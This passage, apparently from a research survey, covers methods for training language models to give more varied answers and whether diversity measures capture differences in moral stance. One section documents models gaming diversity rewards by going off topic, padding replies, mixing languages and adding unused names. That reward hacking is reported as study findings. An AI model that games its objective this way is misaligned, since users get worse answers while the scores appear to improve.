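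Multiplication still sets a weight implicitly, because the result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, as it does with inverse probability scaling. Suppose the man with the dating-site problem gets four replies, two of them equivalent.

| Reply | Reward | Diversity | Product | Product if every reward is 10 higher | Product if every reward is 2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband first | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 7.27 | −0.73 |
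| Husband first, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 7.27 | −0.73 |
| Tell her now | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 11.00 | −1.00 |
| Say nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 10.50 | −1.50 |

With the original rewards, "say nothing" comes last. Adding 10 to every reward lifts it well above the advice to speak to the husband, so training makes it more likely. Subtracting 2 makes all the rewards negative, and "tell her now" then scores below the duplicates even though it is the best reply and a rare one. Ordinary GRPO would treat all three cases alike. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore partly determines how strongly training rewards variety. The problem does not arise in mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 however unusual it is.

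### What the classifier counts as the same

For open-ended prompts, Li and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, to judge whether two responses to the same prompt were semantically equivalent. They used 1,000 human-labeled pairs from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts distinct answers. On another 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human annotators 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o and o1-mini did. The prompt for those two models defined two responses as equivalent if the second would not give the reader substantially new or different information.

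For mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled whether pairs of solutions written by eight models used different strategies. It was told to count an algebraic and a geometric solution as different, as well as two solutions that shared a general approach but differed in crucial steps. A second classifier trained on these labels reproduced them 89% of the time, but nobody checked the labels against human judgements.

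### DARLING on chat and mathematics

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They compared DARLING with GRPO, DivPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness, a version of GRPO that gives improbable answers a higher reward. The last column gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Creative writing (Elo rating) | Distinct answers |
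|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, starting model | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

GRPO cut the smaller model's variety by more than half, while DARLING kept all of it and improved quality the most. Part of the difference came from dropping the division by the standard deviation, not from the diversity bonus. That change alone raised plain GRPO's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, a gain equal to more than half of DARLING's advantage. It also made the diversity reward far more effective. With the division left in, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers, fewer than DivPO.

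The count of distinct answers is also not an independent test, because NoveltyBench's classifier and DARLING's were trained on the same human labels. DARLING did not improve quality on one set of hard prompts, where it won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9%, although the margins of error overlap.

A program checks the answers in the mathematics tests, so the results don't depend on anyone's definition of variety. Across four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single attempts was 26.9% when trained with DARLING, up from 23.4% with GRPO. The share of problems it solved within 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points on single attempts and 10.2 points within 128. DARLING improved both kinds of accuracy, whereas Soft Preference Learning had often raised one and lowered the other.

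### Distance to the nearest alternative

Two methods from autumn 2026 replace DARLING's multiplication with a quality threshold. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one of them, Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment (MoDA). During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each with a different numbered role in its instructions ("You are role 1", and so on). The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how to make them differ. Users can supply the role numbers to get varied answers or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

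Each answer earns a quality reward, a diversity reward if its quality is high enough, and penalties for excessive length, switching language, and faulty format or mention of the role. The diversity reward is the distance to the most similar of the other five answers:

d(yᵢ) = the smallest value of (1 − cos(eᵢ,eⱼ)) / 2 over all j ≠ i

Here eᵢ is the embedding of answer yᵢ, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. MoDA's score is stricter than DARLING's average. If the six answers were three pairs of duplicates, DARLING would give each answer a diversity score of 0.8, because it differs from four of the other five, while MoDA would give each a score of zero.

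The quality threshold depends on the prompt. A reward model scores five answers from the untrained model, and the threshold is

lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is set to 0.5 for illustration, the threshold is 3.5 and four of the five original answers would pass. The threshold therefore excludes answers that are poor by the starting model's standards but does not require good ones.

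In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt, rotating through the roles. The three middle columns below show results on Infinite-Chat, a set of open-ended questions. The "difference score" comes from a small classifier trained to judge whether one answer implies the other.

| Model | Accuracy on seven benchmarks | Embedding distance | Effective number of answers | Difference score | NoveltyBench quality |
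|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9% | 0.132 | 1.83 | 0.400 | 4.58 |
| DARLING, same training data | 57.9% | 0.203 | 2.33 | 0.430 | 5.24 |
| DivPO | 66.2% | 0.274 | 2.86 | 0.410 | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 0.482 | 4.40 | 0.472 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 75.8% | 0.136 | 1.85 | 0.400 | 4.90 |
| MoDA, with reasoning | 76.8% | 0.909 | 9.04 | 0.600 | 3.39 |

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the starting model. The results in the table need more caution because the size of the improvement clearly depends on the measure. Without reasoning, embedding distance, which is close to what training rewarded, rose by 265%. The difference score, which training did not use, rose by 18%, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

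The benchmark accuracy was measured on single answers without roles, so it doesn't show how good the varied answers are. *Forty Shades of Blue* nevertheless uses it as the quality score for Infinite-Chat. NoveltyBench does score the varied answers. With reasoning switched on, MoDA, the most varied model, gave ten answers with almost nothing in common, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, even though this score favours models that offer several distinct good ideas. The researchers report no human evaluation.

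### Genre, tone, style and names

Embedding distance reduces every kind of difference to one number. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) instead presents DIVLM, a two-phase method that specifies which features of a story should vary.

In the first phase, they continue pre-training a base model on 18 million tokens of fiction from 150 books. The resulting model does not follow instructions well. To restore this ability, they subtract the original base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version and add 60% of the difference to the new model's weights. Adding a larger share makes the stories more reliable but less varied.

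The second phase uses GRPO with ten stories per prompt. A language model judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral). The reward is highest when the categories appear equally often. With ten stories and three tones, the most even split is four, three and three. If eight stories are sombre and two are neutral, the sombre count is four above the nearest ideal count, so each sombre story earns 0.33. The neutral count is only one below, so each neutral story earns 0.83. A fourth score is higher for stories whose characters and places have names that the other stories don't use.

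Quality is the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, is complete, and avoids comments addressed to the user. A story earns the diversity reward only if it passes at least two. Very short, incoherent or otherwise malformed stories get −1.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared DIVLM with Chung and colleagues' deviation-weighted DPO and with Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which rewards the spread of a whole group's embeddings. They retrained both earlier methods on their own data. For the human ratings, three evaluators read five stories for each of 30 prompts and scored each set of five from 1 to 5.

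| Llama-3.1-8B | Quality checks | Average diversity reward | Embedding distance | Human rating, quality | Human rating, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 | n/a | n/a |
| DQO | 0.983 | 0.380 | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Deviation-weighted DPO | 0.534 | 0.638 | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DIVLM | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

The human ratings are the best evidence for DIVLM, because the judge that labelled stories in training also produced the automatic diversity scores. Human evaluators rated DIVLM's stories as clearly more varied than those of both competitors and no worse in quality. They did not rate the starting model's stories, so their ratings don't show how much DIVLM improved on it.

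Deviation-weighted DPO looks much worse here than in Chung and colleagues' own tests. Only 1.7% of its stories passed the completeness check, perhaps because the others reached the 700-token limit. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that poor quality may also have lowered its diversity rating.

Both phases of DIVLM, pre-training on fiction and reinforcement learning, increased the average diversity reward. Reinforcement learning alone raised it from 0.378 to 0.447. Pre-training alone raised it to 0.570, but only 11% of the stories were complete. The two phases together raised it to 0.705.

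### How models game a diversity reward

A model games a diversity reward when it earns a higher score without giving the reader more worthwhile answers. The easiest way is to go off topic, since an irrelevant answer differs from every sensible one. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests this by changing MoDA's reward. Accuracy is again the average over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
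|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with quality threshold | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

This is strong evidence for a threshold. MoDA also gives diversity a weight of 100, and without the threshold that weight ruins the answers given under a role. The threshold's benefit for variety is harder to measure, because MoDA's embedding distance on Infinite-Chat is 0.257 in this comparison but 0.482 in the main results. A version with only one role reached 0.239 in the same comparison, so the separate roles seem to add little variety.

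Some errors still get through. When asked for a reply to the chess opening 1. b3, one of MoDA's roles gave a second move for White, though it was Black's turn. DIVLM's threshold can let a story ignore the prompt. Doing so fails one of three checks and loses a third of a point, so it increases the total reward whenever it raises the diversity reward by more than that. DIVLM's stories still followed the prompt 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the starting model, so training made them ignore it only slightly more often.

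A model can also make its answers differ by adding text, and reward models often score long answers higher anyway. MoDA's length penalty applies only above 512 tokens, so a reply that should take one line can be heavily padded without penalty. When the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B, it began to add preambles such as "As a model…", and its NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the preambles recovered less than half of the loss. The model also mixed languages so badly that the researchers raised the penalty for this at least a hundredfold.

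DARLING has no separate length penalty, and its answers show some signs of padding. One test prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation needed. The starting model replied "Amazon" four times. The model trained with DARLING named three different shops in four replies, but justified each choice in several lines. DIVLM's training tended to shorten its stories, but a penalty for stories below the starting model's average length kept them at about 480 words.

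Superficial differences are the hardest to prevent, because they can appear in good answers of normal length. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. Chat quality hardly changed, but the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, the model often earned the reward by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its accuracy on single attempts fell below GRPO's. DARLING's classifier blocks these tricks by comparing meaning, but it disagrees with human annotators on about one pair of answers in five, and training may exploit its mistakes.

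MoDA's embeddings can also register answers as different when they differ only superficially. When asked for a rum cocktail, three of its roles produced drinks called "Jungle Drifter", "Midnight Mallard" and "Phantom of the Caribbean", but all three contain dark rum, pineapple juice, lime juice and something sweet.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found and largely closed a similar loophole involving names. Their original formula averaged repetition over all the names in a story, so a model could raise its score by adding new names without removing the repeated ones. A story with three names, one of which appears in all ten stories in the group, scores (1 − 1/3)⁵, or 0.13. Adding nine unique names raises this to (1 − 1/12)⁵, or 0.65. Models trained this way used 62 different names per group of ten stories, compared with 28 for the starting model. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos then capped the number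 of names in the denominator at what the starting model would use. The number of different names fell to 26 per group, and the number of repeated names fell from 2.8 to 1.5, compared with 4.7 for the starting model. But none of DIVLM's four features measures plot, so ten stories could vary in all four and still follow the same sequence of events.

### "Different" as a design choice

An experiment with DIVLM shows how much the reward's definition of variety matters. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced DIVLM's four-part reward with embedding distance and kept the rest of the method. The two models were almost equally varied by embedding distance, at 0.230 and 0.226. But in an average group of stories, the model trained on embedding distance covered only 62% of the possible tones and 54% of the styles, compared with 83% and 80% for ordinary DIVLM. Its tones and styles were also less varied than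 before reinforcement learning.

None of the three methods used a classifier of moral or political position. Their measures could reward variety on a moral question even if the verdict stayed the same, as could DivPO's model judge, which looked for unusual words and phrasing. DARLING's classifier can treat two replies as different when they make the same recommendation for different reasons. Li and colleagues count this as a strength. Two of the four wallet replies named the same shop, and the paper calls them meaningfully distinct because their explanations differed. On a moral question, such a classifier might encourage new reasons for the usual verdict.

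A developer could add verdicts to DIVLM's list of categories, but the reward would then favour replies split equally among them. Ten replies to the man with the dating-site problem would score highest if they split four, three and three, even if nearly everyone agreed on one verdict.

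## What measures of variety reveal about moral position

A higher diversity score after training with one of these objectives shows that the model's moral views have become more varied only if several conditions hold. The answers must differ in their verdicts or the grounds for them, not only in wording. The verdict must be the advice the model gives the user, not the opinion of a character in a story. The verdicts must also differ between answers, because a single answer can list several views. If the developer wants to claim that the model represents what people think, each verdict must appear about as often as people hold it.

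### Four sets of replies

Suppose a model answers the man with the dating-site problem four times. Each row below describes one possible set of four replies.

| The four replies | Verdicts in the set | Grounds in the set | Options set out in each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell her" in four wordings, always because she has a right to know | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Tell her", for the sake of her rights, her trust in her brother, her health or her savings | 1 | 4 | 1 |
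| Two replies for telling her and two against, all in order to protect her | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A balanced reply that sets out all three options and recommends none, repeated four times | none | the same each time | 3 |

The replies with four grounds agree on what to do, but a reader learns more from all of them than from one. The protective replies share a principle but contradict each other because they disagree on a factual question, whether the news would hurt the sister more now or later. Measuring only principles would show no variety among the protective replies, and measuring only verdicts would show none among the replies with four grounds.

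The balanced reply gives a user all three options at once, but the user gets nothing new by asking again. A model can therefore cover several options within each answer without varying its answers, or the reverse.

### How entropy divides between verdicts and wording

If each answer takes exactly one stance, the entropy of a model's answers splits into two parts:

H(answer) = H(stance) + H(answer given stance)

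The total variety of a model's answers has two parts. The first is how evenly the model divides its answers among the stances, and the second is the average variety of answers within a stance, weighted by how often the model takes each stance. An increase in either part can raise the total, so the total can rise even when the model divides its answers less evenly among the stances, if variety within stances increases by more.

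Suppose a model takes stance A 80% of the time, with 100 equally likely wordings, and stance B 20% of the time, with 10 equally likely wordings. The table shows the effect of a global temperature of 2, which replaces each answer's probability with its square root and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Entropy is in bits, so an even choice between two stances has an entropy of 1.

| | Share of A | Share of B | H(stance) | H(answer given stance) | H(answer) |
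|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 5.98 | 6.70 |
| Global temperature 2 | 86% | 14% | 0.58 | 6.19 | 6.77 |

Raising the global temperature makes the answers more varied overall but makes the minority stance, B, rarer. Each of the 10 wordings of B starts with a probability of 2%, and each of the 100 wordings of A with 0.8%. A higher temperature pulls all 110 wordings towards the same probability, so the wordings of B become less likely and those of A more likely. At an extremely high temperature, B's share would fall from 20% to nearly 10 out of 110, or 9%.

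For equally likely wordings, the odds of A against B at global temperature T are

(m_A/m_B)^(1/T) · (n_A/n_B)^(1 − 1/T)

where m is a stance's original share and n is its number of wordings. In the example this is √4 · √10, or about 6.3 to 1. If both stances had the same number of wordings, the odds would fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and B's share would rise to a third. If B had the 100 wordings and A the 10, B would rise to 61% and become the majority view. The result depends on how many ways the model has of writing each view, which has no necessary connection with how many people hold it. The earlier 80/20 calculation for Soft Preference Learning treated each position as a single answer, so this effect could not appear there.

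When each answer also rests on a single ground, the second part divides again:

H(answer given stance) = H(ground given stance) + H(answer given stance and ground)

There are usually far more ways to word an argument than there are arguments, so total entropy can increase most through changes in wording.

### What common measures register

Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, examined 188 papers that measure diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names. They compared these with a scheme with three dimensions: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). About half fit the scheme. Of those, category counts and average distances were the most common, and almost none measured balance alone.

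Balance matters when measuring the variety of moral verdicts. Sixteen replies to the man contain three verdicts whether they split 14–1–1 or 6–5–5 between his three options. The effective number of verdicts, which also reflects how evenly the replies are split, is 1.6 for the first split and 3.0 for the second.

The next table shows how six types of measure are likely to behave. Compression measures how much a file-compression program can shrink a set of answers, and repetitive text shrinks more. For judged content, a person or model decides whether two answers differ in meaning. For judged perspective, the judge identifies the position each answer takes.

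| Measure | Would it register a changed verdict? | Would it register changed grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique attributes, such as names or occupations | Only if the verdict is one of the attributes | Only if the grounds are among the attributes |
| Unique words | Barely, if the rest of the wording stays the same | Usually, but rewording has the same effect |
| Compression | Barely, if the rest of the wording stays the same | Usually, but rewording has the same effect |
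| Embedding distance | Often weakly | Usually, if the new grounds introduce a new topic |
| Judged content | Usually | Usually, but often without separating it from a changed verdict |
| Judged perspective | Yes, if the judge identifies the verdict correctly | Only if the judge records grounds separately |

Several of these measures increase more when an answer gives new reasons than when it gives a new verdict, because new reasons bring new vocabulary, while a verdict can change with one word. Replacing "should" with "shouldn't" in "You should tell her, because you want to protect her" reverses the advice but adds only one new word to the set. "It would be best to let your sister know, since keeping quiet leaves her exposed" gives the same advice as the original sentence but adds thirteen new words.

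*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) introduced a way to test whether a measure detects variety of content. Crowdworkers write sets of responses with either high or low variety of content and are encouraged to vary their words in both, so a measure that depends on wording alone has little basis for telling the sets apart. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures based on overlapping word sequences agreed little with measures based on content. The word-based measures did well on high-quality text, but their accuracy sometimes fell below 40% on low-quality text, while the content-based ones remained accurate. A training method that produces more errors could therefore appear, on a word-based measure, to produce more ideas.

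Embeddings capture content better but can be poor at separating opposite sides of a question. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, combined a claim with an instruction to find arguments for or against it, then retrieved the arguments whose embeddings were most similar to that of the combined text. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models they tried, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that specified the side changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

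Further training reduced the share of wrong-side arguments to 2%, so embeddings can be trained to represent stance. But on another test set, the share of arguments that took the requested side on the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. The experiment is only indirect evidence about diversity scores because it compares instructions with arguments, not answers with each other. Still, it gives a reason to expect that "tell her" and "don't tell her" will often have similar embeddings.

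A judge that compares meaning avoids some of these problems, but it may count new reasons for the same advice as a difference, as DARLING's classifier can. Judges also make mistakes. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests whether language models can tell opinions apart, using several rewordings of each opinion drawn from the debate website Kialo and from Reddit discussions. The models tended to overestimate the number of viewpoints and to misclassify concessions. A judge that made these errors could count three wordings of one view as three views, or assign a reply that begins "She has a right to know, but…" to the wrong side.

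### Themes, emotions and style in fiction

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than wording. It is a study of how post-training changes the themes, emotions and style of stories. The researchers used four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Given the opening of a human story, each version wrote five continuations, which the researchers compared with the author's own. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), a workshop collection called Tell Me a Story (230) and the self-publishing site StoryStar (100).

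The measure for themes is how much the distance in embedding space between consecutive sentences varies within a story. A story that stays on one subject and then turns sharply to another scores higher than one that moves in equal steps. On *New Yorker* stories, the score was 0.105 for the human writers, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 after DPO and reinforcement learning. The final model's sentences were slightly further apart than the human writers' sentences, but more evenly spaced.

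A classifier then assigned an emotion to every sentence. The approximate shares for *New Yorker* stories were as follows.

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The figures reported by Li, Zhu and colleagues support the finding that the final model's stories are less emotionally charged than the human ones, but not their broader claim that it ended up further from the human authors than the base model was on each of these emotions. The final model is closer than the base model on conflict and on surprise or curiosity, and about equally far away on neutral sentences.

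The style results are more informative about differences between answers. Variation in style across stories was six times the human level in the base model and about half the human level in the final one. Variation among five continuations of the same opening also fell, to roughly 40% of the base model's level. Style differences between the three collections almost disappeared too. Part of the change between the base model and supervised fine-tuning may come from the prompt, because the base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it.

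None of these scores records a moral position. A story about the man and his sister could end with her thanking him or with her cutting him off, and both versions could have the same thematic rhythm, emotions and style. Emotion is a particularly poor substitute for stance. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) point out in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* that people can express the same stance in positive or negative language. In their data, knowing a tweet's sentiment helped identify its stance but was not enough.

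### Characters and the model's own advice

The opinions of fictional characters are also a poor measure of a model's moral position. If a prompt asks for a character and the model invents a welder who believes in telling the truth whatever the consequences, that belief is part of the character. A model can write a hundred people with a hundred different views and still give the same advice every time a user asks what to do. The wider range of occupations that DivPO produced is even weaker evidence about moral position, because it includes no opinions.

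*POW* (2025) makes a similar distinction for politics. It compares a model's default position, which appears when the prompt specifies no role, with its political Overton window, the range of positions the model will argue for on request. Most of the models had a left-leaning and liberal default. The window grew with successive versions of Meta's Llama, from Llama 2 to Llama 4, until it covered up to 50% of the political map. A wider window does not show that the model's default has moved or become more varied.

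Stories can still provide some evidence about a model's stance if their plots or narrators consistently favour one side, for example if honesty always turns out well whatever the characters believe. A judge would have to identify the side each story favours, which is harder than listing its characters' views. Asking the model for advice many times is a more direct way to assess its stance.

### Latent perspectives in book reviews

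Book reviews come closer to stance because each one gives an opinion. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared human and generated reviews of 100 books from Goodreads. For each book, they divided 1,000 human reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar embeddings into "aspects", such as the plot or the author's pace of publication. They then counted how many of each review's sentences fell under each aspect, and sorted the reviews into five groups, which they call perspectives. They used another 500 human reviews of each book as a comparison.

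The models received either a plain request or a different persona for each review. The table shows the share of human aspects and perspectives that the generated reviews covered.

| Model | Aspects, plain prompt | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (mini version) | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
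| Gemini 2.5 (Flash version) | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |

With personas, Gemini mentioned almost every aspect that people mention, but it combined them in much the same way each time. Its reviews of a book fell into an average of 1.64 of the five perspective groups, compared with 4.88 (97.6%) for human reviews. Among these three models, Gemini had the highest coverage of aspects and the lowest coverage of perspectives, so its rank depends on the measure.

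Star ratings are a simpler check because each one is a verdict on the book. On ten of the books, human ratings averaged 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.30, while GPT-4.1's averaged 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.57. With personas, its average fell to 3.48, close to the human average, but its standard deviation rose only to 0.70, so its ratings still showed much less disagreement than people's.

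In this study, a "perspective" is a pattern of topics, and two reviewers can discuss the same topics and reach opposite conclusions. Majer and colleagues tested the aspect groups by asking GPT-4.1 to pick out a sentence that belonged to a different group. It succeeded 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so most groups were coherent. But in one error printed in the paper, a group about must-read lists contains both "Read this book before you die" and a reviewer who can't see why the book is on such a list. These sentences take different sides on the same subject, the kind of difference that embeddings also failed to capture in the argument-retrieval test.

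### Several views in one answer

A diversity score can also fall while each answer usefully covers more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training moves variety from the set of answers into each answer. They gave 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

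Most of the base model's answers said yes or no. The chat model usually presented both sides, and its five answers to a question agreed with each other more often. Its answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, the researchers found that most of the content that appeared only in the base model's answers came from unhelpful ones. They conclude that the apparent loss of diversity is largely the result of better quality control and of combining several answers into one.

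That is a good reason not to treat every fall in diversity as a loss of information. Information about the model's verdict may still be lost, because an answer that lists the arguments for and against does not show which side the model would take. The entropy identity can include such answers only if "both" counts as a separate stance. Stance entropy is then one bit for a model that says yes half the time and no half the time, and zero for a model that always presents both sides, even though each of the second model's answers contains two views instead of one.

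Developers can also train a model directly to cover several views within one answer, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does. Success at this would not show that the model's verdicts vary from one answer to the next, and a model whose verdicts do vary might do badly at it. The better objective depends partly on the user. Someone who asks once benefits from seeing several views together, while a researcher who uses the model to simulate many respondents needs its answers to differ.

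### Spread and population match

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced names for three ways in which a model can reflect human disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, define them as follows:

- Overton pluralism means representing the range of views that people support on a question. A set of answers can do this, and so can a single answer that combines them.
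- Steerable pluralism means responding faithfully when the prompt specifies a perspective, group, role or value.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each response about as often as a stated group of people does.

The last of these is what this reference calls population match. In symbols,

P_M(y|x,g) ≈ P_H(y|x,g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model shows Overton pluralism if it covers all three positions. It shows steerable pluralism if it follows an instruction to put access for people with limited mobility first. Distributional pluralism requires shares close to 50%, 30% and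 20%.

By Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, diversity, entropy or coverage without matching frequencies does not count as distributional pluralism. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes its aim as distributional pluralism but measures how much of the range of human responses a model covers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore classify it under Overton pluralism, though they call the case borderline.

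The distinction is necessary because a model's stances can become more diverse while matching people's stances less closely. In the wording example, suppose people split 80/20 between A and B, so the original model matches them exactly. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, measures the mismatch. At a global temperature of 2, it rises from zero to 0.06. If B had the 100 wordings and A the 10, the same temperature would increase stance diversity, raising entropy from 0.72 to 0.96 bits, but the distance would be 0.41. When nearly everyone agrees, a model that matches people should give nearly the same verdict every time.

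The distance can also be small when a model omits an answer entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the model gives 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. In another example, 80% of one group and 20% of a second, equally large group choose A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares matches the combined population perfectly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Anyone who claims that a model matches a population therefore has to say which population they mean.

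Measuring Overton pluralism also requires evidence from people, because a model can seem to cover more views by inventing some. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure both coverage, the share of human-supported views that the model presents, and validity, the share of the model's views that people support. If people support four views and a model presents three of them plus three that nobody supports, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. Paraphrases of the same view have to be merged before views are counted. PluralEval, a benchmark described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, builds its list of views by extracting individual opinions from real online discussions and grouping those that match.

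Comparing verdicts does not measure the reasons behind them, even when the verdicts match perfectly, as Wu and Bodhwani also note. A model could advise telling the sister exactly as often as people do, but for reasons that few of them share. Testing for this requires recording people's reasons as well as their choices.

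## Tests on political statements and moral dilemmas

A direct test of stance diversity is to ask a model the same contested question many times and record which side each answer takes. Slocum and colleagues ran such a test on Soft Preference Learning (SPL), their method of weighting the entropy term separately. They used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 60 statements on economic and social issues. One statement is that class divides people more than nationality does. Each model wrote 32 open-ended answers to every statement, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with no neutral option.

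For each statement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 32 scores. It is zero if every answer gets the same score, and 1.5 if half the answers strongly agree and half strongly disagree. On the median statement, SPL at a global temperature of 2 had a larger spread than ordinary DPO. Raising DPO's token temperature to 1.4 produced a similar spread, but its text was much less coherent than SPL's in the printed examples.

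How much this result says about variety of opinion depends on what GPT-4o-mini was scoring.

### Scores for garbled and hedged answers

DPO at a token temperature of 1.4 produced one of the printed answers to the statement about class. The answer starts by conceding that class sometimes divides people more than nationality does, then breaks down into run-together words, code and scraps of other languages. A readable stretch near the end calls the statement "partially valid". GPT-4o-mini gave this answer a 4, for strong agreement. The ordinary DPO answer says that class and nationality both matter and takes no clear side, but it received a 2, for disagreement.

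Another statement is about supporting one's country whether it is right or wrong. Ordinary DPO and the high-temperature version both generated answers in favor of loyalty that leaves room for criticism. One answer scored 2 and the other scored 1, although the lower-scoring answer differs mainly in its stray fragments of text.

A few such scores can create a large spread. Suppose a model gives the same mild disagreement 32 times, but four answers are garbled and the judge gives those a 4 instead of a 2. The standard deviation is then 0.66. A model whose stance does vary, with 24 answers that disagree and 8 that agree, gets only 0.43 if the judge gives the first group a 2 and the second a 3. Hedged answers cause a similar problem because the scale has no midpoint. If the judge gives half of 32 hedged answers a 2 and the other half a 3, the standard deviation is 0.5 even though the model never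 took a side. If the judge gives them all a 2, the standard deviation is zero and the model appears to disagree consistently.

Garbled text can also lower a diversity score. In their chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how varied the perspectives were in sets of four answers, and it often rated low-quality sets as less varied. Its ratings of content diversity also fell at the highest temperatures, while its ratings of logical disagreement kept rising, so the direction of the error depends on what the judge is rating.

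These problems affect the DPO result at high token temperature more than the SPL result, since SPL's answers remained readable. SPL's answers still contained errors, though. Its answer about class agreed with the statement but relied on a muddled quotation that it attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon. Having a person score a sample of the answers, leaving out the incoherent ones, could show how much of SPL's extra spread comes from changes of position.

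### Spread without a population

Slocum and colleagues conclude that SPL models can represent a wider range of societal viewpoints in proportion to how common they are, but the political test includes no human answers to compare with. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement and 20% disagree. If agreeing scores 3 and disagreeing scores 2, their answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, and so would the answers of a model that reversed those percentages.

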